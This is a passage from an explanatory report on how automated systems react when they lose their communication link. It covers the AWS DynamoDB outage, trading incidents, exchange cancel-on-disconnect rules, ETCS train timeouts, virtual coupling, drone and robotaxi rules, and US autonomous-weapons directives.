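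Running three processes protected AWS against the failure of one, but it also made this conflict possible, because a single process would have applied its plans in order.

### Why recovery took all night

Engineers restored the address records in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours because other systems had fallen behind in the meantime.

| Pacific time | What happened |
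|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty |
| 12.38 a.m. | Engineers identify the address records as the cause |
| 2.25 a.m. | The records are back, and programs reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 4.14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 5.28 a.m. | All servers have valid leases again |
| 9.36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic removal of capacity that seems faulty |
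| 10.36 a.m. | New servers receive their network settings at normal speed |
| 2.20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

The first delay came from leases. AWS rents out virtual servers that run on its physical machines, and a management program needs a lease on a machine to start new virtual servers there. It renews the leases every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage the renewals failed and leases gradually expired. Virtual servers that were already running continued normally, so the fallback protected existing customers. But when DynamoDB returned, the management programs had to renew a very large number of leases at once.

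Attempts to renew the leases took so long that they expired before finishing, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has to renew 10,000 leases, can renew 20 a second and gives up on each attempt after 300 s. If it works on all of them in parallel, it needs 500 s, so every attempt expires and no lease is renewed. If engineers admit 2,000 at a time, each batch takes 100 s and the program renews all the leases in 500 s. AWS recovered in a similar way, by limiting new work and restarting the programs to clear their queues.

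AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers cautiously tried several measures before finding one that worked. The backlog then moved to the next system. New virtual servers started before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks on them failed, passed and failed again.

Removing one faulty component is sensible, but here failed checks took so much working equipment out of service that some customers did not have enough capacity left. Engineers turned off the automatic removal to restore the capacity. AWS later promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove when checks fail.

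AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but an account-checking system returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. This would not have happened if the system had failed to respond, because the site could bypass it in that case.

### What stopping and continuing cost

In each incident, some programs continued when they should have stopped, or people had to stop something to limit the damage.

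| Incident | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | More than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, later cancelled | Five seconds without futures trading |
| Nasdaq | Unknown, because trading stopped | About three hours without trading in its shares |
| Knight | More than $460 million in about 45 minutes | Delayed customer orders, had Knight disconnected the router |
| GitHub | A day of reduced service and conflicting data to merge | Less than a minute without new writes, had the system waited |
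| Amazon | An address record that engineers had to repair by hand | A short delay to one update, had the process rejected its old plan |

Only the flash crash comes close to a direct comparison of stopping and continuing, because futures paused while shares continued to trade. For Knight, GitHub and Amazon, any figure for the harm from stopping is an estimate of what would have happened. The companies' own reports may also leave out their customers' losses.

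The incidents still suggest that a short stop does less lasting harm than a wrong action. A stop mainly delays work, but a wrong trade or a conflicting database entry remains after the fault ends, and other programs may already have acted on it. Stopping briefly is therefore usually the better choice when a program's next action would be hard to undo and nobody urgently needs it.

Long stops differ from short ones because work accumulates. GitHub had millions of delayed notifications, and Amazon's expired leases held up new servers for hours after the database had recovered. During the Amazon outage, callers to companies that used its call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Because of the backlog, a fallback that stops many programs at once also needs a way to restart them gradually.

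When a firm stops trading, the cost may fall on others. A market maker that withdrew during the 2010 flash crash protected its own money, while investors who still had to sell received worse prices. No single firm could have prevented this by continuing to trade, since it would have had to buy from everyone who was selling. Only the exchanges could halt trading for all buyers and sellers at once.

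When a trading program stops, the firm running it still owns the shares it has bought. If the program loses its connection, its orders may also remain on the exchange, where other traders can accept them at outdated prices unless the exchange cancels them.

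## What rules and specifications require when the link is lost

A trading program that loses its connection can no longer withdraw its orders, so exchanges offer to cancel them automatically. Such rules show how engineers and regulators chose to respond to link loss, how long an agent may wait, and who bears the consequences of a false alarm.

### Exchanges: cancelling a disconnected trader's orders

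A resting order stays on the exchange until someone accepts it or the trader withdraws it. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a service that cancels a user's resting futures and options orders when their connection to its futures exchange fails involuntarily. The service is free, and it is on by default for new connections unless a firm asks to have it removed. It does not cancel orders that the trader marked as good until cancelled or good until a certain date.

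Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, Cboe cancels a firm's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message, so that the orders don't get stuck in an unknown state. Each firm chooses its own interval of at least 5 s, so the shortest possible wait is 10 s, which is a long time in a market where programs trade within fractions of a second. A longer interval causes fewer false alarms but leaves outdated orders open for longer.

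Cancellation removes a firm's orders but leaves the contracts it already holds, and some of those orders may be hedges that limit the contracts' risk. Suppose a firm owns 100 E-mini contracts and has an order to sell them if the price falls by 10 points. Each point is worth $50 per contract, so the order should limit the loss to about $50,000. If a disconnection cancels the order and the price falls by 40 points before the firm reconnects, the loss is $200,000.

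On CME, the firm can avoid this by marking the protective order as good until cancelled, but then it cannot withdraw that order while disconnected. On Cboe, a connection setting determines whether cancellation includes such long-lasting orders.

The trader bears the cost of a false alarm. CME leaves users to re-enter their orders, and its contract form, the *CME Cancel on Disconnect Request*, excludes liability for losses, including lost profits.

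An exchange may also cut a connection on purpose. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, staff can disconnect a program that disrupts the market if its owner does not correct the problem promptly. The program's existing orders stay active unless automatic cancellation applies. Isolating a misbehaving agent therefore stops its new messages, but the messages it has already sent may still have effects.

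### Railways: permission to use reserved track

Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), a train may move only with a movement authority, permission to travel to a set point within set speed limits. On lines that use radio signalling, a control centre called the Radio Block Centre reserves the track and sends the authority to the train. The train's computer calculates where it must start braking to stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

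A train that loses its radio link is therefore in no immediate danger. The track ahead is reserved up to the end of its authority, and the onboard computer will stop it there. The control centre keeps the track reserved until it knows that the train has left, so the two sides stay safe without having to agree that the link has failed. Parts of an authority can also have time limits, like leases.

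However, the control centre cannot warn a disconnected train about a new danger, such as a landslide on the reserved track. A timeout limits how long this can last. The European Union Agency for Railways' *T_NVCONTACT* defines it as the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the Radio Block Centre before the train reacts. Each railway chooses the timeout and the reaction, which can be emergency braking, ordinary braking or nothing. If the reaction is a "train trip", the emergency brakes stop the train. The driver's display then shows "Communication error", according to the agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*.

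Suppose a train travels at 160 km/h, brakes at 1 m/s² and has a timeout of 20 s. If the link fails just before a landslide, the train covers 890 m before it starts braking and another 990 m before it stops. With a timeout of 10 s, it would stop 440 m sooner.

The shorter timeout would cause far more false alarms. If messages arrive every 5 s and 1 per cent are lost independently, a train that brakes after two missing messages in a row does so unnecessarily about once every 14 hours. A train that waits for four does so about once in 16 years of continuous running. A platoon with a usable margin of 0.3 s cannot wait that long to avoid false alarms.

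A false alarm disrupts passengers and the trains behind, and restarting can take time. The agency's manual describes a restart procedure in which the signaller issues an authorisation and revokes any order to remain at a standstill. The manual also provides for deleting an old movement authority still on board, so that the train cannot act on outdated permission.

In 2026 the European Commission added provisions to the train-control rules on radio compatibility between trains and lines. These could prevent some link losses, but they do not change the choice of reaction when a loss occurs.

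### Virtual coupling: giving up the reserved distance

Virtual coupling would let trains run much closer together, like vehicles in a platoon. Ordinary signalling keeps trains far enough apart that one can stop even if the train ahead stops instantly. *Follow me ... discreetly*, an article by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), puts normal braking distances at several hundred metres to a kilometre. A virtually coupled train would rely on the train ahead needing a similar distance to stop, and on a radio message when that train starts to brake.

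The idea is still at the research stage. Europe's Rail's *D48.2* (2026), an operational concept from the European Union's rail research partnership, covers system design, operating strategies and cybersecurity. It identifies threats through workshops and surveys, assesses the risks using established security methods and recommends countermeasures. This is useful preparation for deliberate attacks on the link, but it sets no binding rule for how trains must react to one.

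Europe's Rail's *D48.5* (2026) reports tests of a short-range radio that carries messages between trains and measures the distance between them. The radio lost very few messages at up to 250 m, and its distance measurements were accurate to between 20 and 80 cm. Directional antennas worked better than omnidirectional ones because they picked up less interference. However, a design that relied on one radio for both jobs could lose the messages and the distance measurement together, whereas a car that loses cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) can usually still measure distance with its radar.

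By the same calculation as for the two cars, if two trains with equal brakes are travelling at 160 km/h and 250 m apart, a fallback must start the second braking no more than 5.6 s after the first to avoid a collision. If the first brakes at 1.0 m/s² and the second at only 0.9, the second needs another 110 m to stop, which cuts the allowed delay to about 3 s. Putting the train with the strongest brakes at the back would help, as in the truck platoon trials. If the second train drove 5 m/s slower than the first, the gap would take about two and a half minutes to reach the full stopping distance of 990 m.

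The ordinary ETCS timeout could cause a collision between virtually coupled trains. Suppose two such trains lose contact with the control centre and with each other, and the leading train's timeout expires 6 s before the following train's. The leading train brakes hard, and the following train travels 267 m before it reacts, which is more than the gap between them. The timeout is harmless when each train has its own reserved track, but a specification for virtual coupling would have to make the following train react first, or at least early enough to avoid a collision.

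### Drones: a predictable end to the flight

A drone cannot stop and wait indefinitely, so drone rules usually require a planned response to a lost link without specifying what it must be. European product rules require most of the common classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to restore the link or, if that fails, to end the flight with as little danger to others as possible. They set no time limit and do not specify whether the drone should return or land.

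US rules for small drones are even more general. The pilot must check the control links before take-off and ensure that the drone would not create an undue hazard if it went out of control for any reason. A pilot needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly more than one drone at a time, so the lost-link plan for a drone show depends largely on the conditions of its waiver.

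Operators of larger unmanned aircraft that share airspace with other traffic usually program the lost-link route in advance and associate it with the flight plan. The aircraft can also transmit the code 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that its pilot can no longer control it. This reduces mode disagreement because the code travels through the aircraft's transponder instead of the failed link. Controllers can then keep other aircraft away from the route.

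The three usual responses suit different situations. Returning works if the way back is clear and the drone has enough power. Landing takes less time, but the ground below may be unsuitable. Continuing along a planned route is the most predictable for other traffic, but it keeps a possibly faulty drone in the air for longer. A false alarm wastes a flight, and an unnecessary landing can also endanger people below.

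A new US rule, Part 108, would make it easier to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026, when its content was not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until it takes effect, operators must follow the existing rules and the conditions of their individual approvals.

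### Automated vehicles: stopping without a remote operator

Vehicle rules cover two links, one to a person in the car and one to staff elsewhere. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 s after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². From 25 m/s this takes at least 6 s and 78 m. If the request was unnecessary, the stop disrupts the occupants and following traffic for no reason.

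A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it needs a separate rule for losing contact with the company's staff. California's 2018 regulations for testing driverless cars required a link that gave staff the car's location and status and let them talk to passengers. Companies had to monitor the link continuously and explain how they would do so for all their cars. The regulations set no deadline for reacting to a lost link, but the car had to be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. That condition can be a stop in a fast lane, as happened in the Wuhan stoppage.

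The state began to revise these regulations in 2025. A separate California law, signed in 2024 with new duties from July 2026, lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. It must also give emergency crews beside a car a way to speak to the car's remote staff. The law predates the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 but addresses the same problem, stopped cars blocking the streets. These duties depend on the link, so they would not have helped when Cruise lost contact with its whole fleet in May 2022.

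Guidelines issued by China's transport ministry in 2023 instead set a minimum of one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. A fleet of 100 cars would need at least 34 operators, who could attend to every car within half an hour if each needed ten minutes and the operators could still reach them. A staffing ratio helps operators keep up with requests for help, but it does not protect against a failed connection. After the Wuhan stoppage, the authorities paused new permits, which prevented fleets from growing but did not in itself change how a disconnected car reacts.

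### Directive 3000.09: no new targets, and then no explicit clause

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, to be designed so that they would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. Semi-autonomous weapons are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and they could still attack those already selected when the link failed. The directive set no waiting time before the restriction applied.

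The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced this text and dropped the clause. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of a failure. It keeps a more general requirement that weapons must complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intend or, if they cannot, end it or obtain further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time.

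This works somewhat like a train's movement authority, since the weapon may act without contact as long as it stays within its limits. If it can no longer stay within them, it has to end the attack, because it cannot ask the operator without a link. But a train's authority covers track that nobody else may use, whereas people can enter a weapon's permitted area after the link fails.

The 2023 directive dropped the lost-communications rule, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to attack only targets selected by an operator. A weapon whose fallback mode chose new targets would be autonomous in that mode, and would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon that broke the lost-communications rule would also have needed senior approval. Both versions allow waivers for urgent military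 needs.

The change still matters because designers and testers are no longer explicitly required to check what happens when the link fails. The 2023 directive also exempts some supervised weapons from senior review, including those that defend unmanned vehicles by attacking equipment. Operators must be able to stop these weapons before they do unacceptable damage, but the directive does not specify how operators would do this without a link.

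A weapon that stops because of a false alarm may leave the forces that rely on it without protection, but one that fails to stop may kill people the operator never meant to attack. The 2023 text reflects this conflict by stating that reducing the risk of failure does not mean never attacking.

The directive may have changed again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also reports the order. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it.

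### Comparing the choices

| Rule | Trigger | Time allowed | Required action | Who bears the cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETCS | No safe message from the control centre | Set by the railway | Usually braking | Passengers and following trains |
| CME Group | Involuntary disconnection | Until the exchange detects it | Cancel most resting orders | The trader |
| Cboe | No messages from the firm | Two heartbeats, at least 10 s | Cancel open orders | The trader |
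| European drone rules | Lost data link | Not specified | Restore the link or end the flight predictably | The operator, and possibly people below |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No response from the driver | At least 10 s | Slow to a standstill | Occupants and following traffic |
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Degraded or lost communications | Not specified | Select no new targets | Forces relying on the weapon |

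The railway and exchange rules are the most precise, partly because a train can brake without the control centre and an exchange can cancel orders without the trader. Stopping is also fairly safe in both cases, since the train has reserved track and a cancelled order can do no further harm. Robotaxis also stop, but this is less safe because the lane behind them is not reserved. The rules for drones and weapons limit what the agent may do or require it to be predictable.

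Most of these rules apply to one agent at a time, and some would work better than others if many agents lost the link at once. If a Radio Block Centre fails, all its trains may brake within one timeout, but each has its own track to stop on. If a network failure disconnects most market makers, automatic cancellation protects each firm but leaves the market without buyers, as in 2010. Only a trading halt, which is a separate rule, would also stop the remaining sellers.

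Neither the general European requirement nor the US one specifies how drones should stay apart if they all lose their links at the same time. Giving each drone its own return height would work for small groups. Heights spaced 5 m apart between 20 m and the usual legal limit of about 120 m would fit 21 drones, far fewer than the 500 in the Melbourne show.

The 2025 proposal for Part 108 came closer to addressing the problem. According to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), flight supervisors could not be responsible for more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The limit would depend on what counts as an emergency. Suppose a supervisor needs two minutes to help each drone, and each has ten minutes of power left. The supervisor could look after 20 drones if only one is likely to fail at a time, but only five if all of them might lose their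 links at once.
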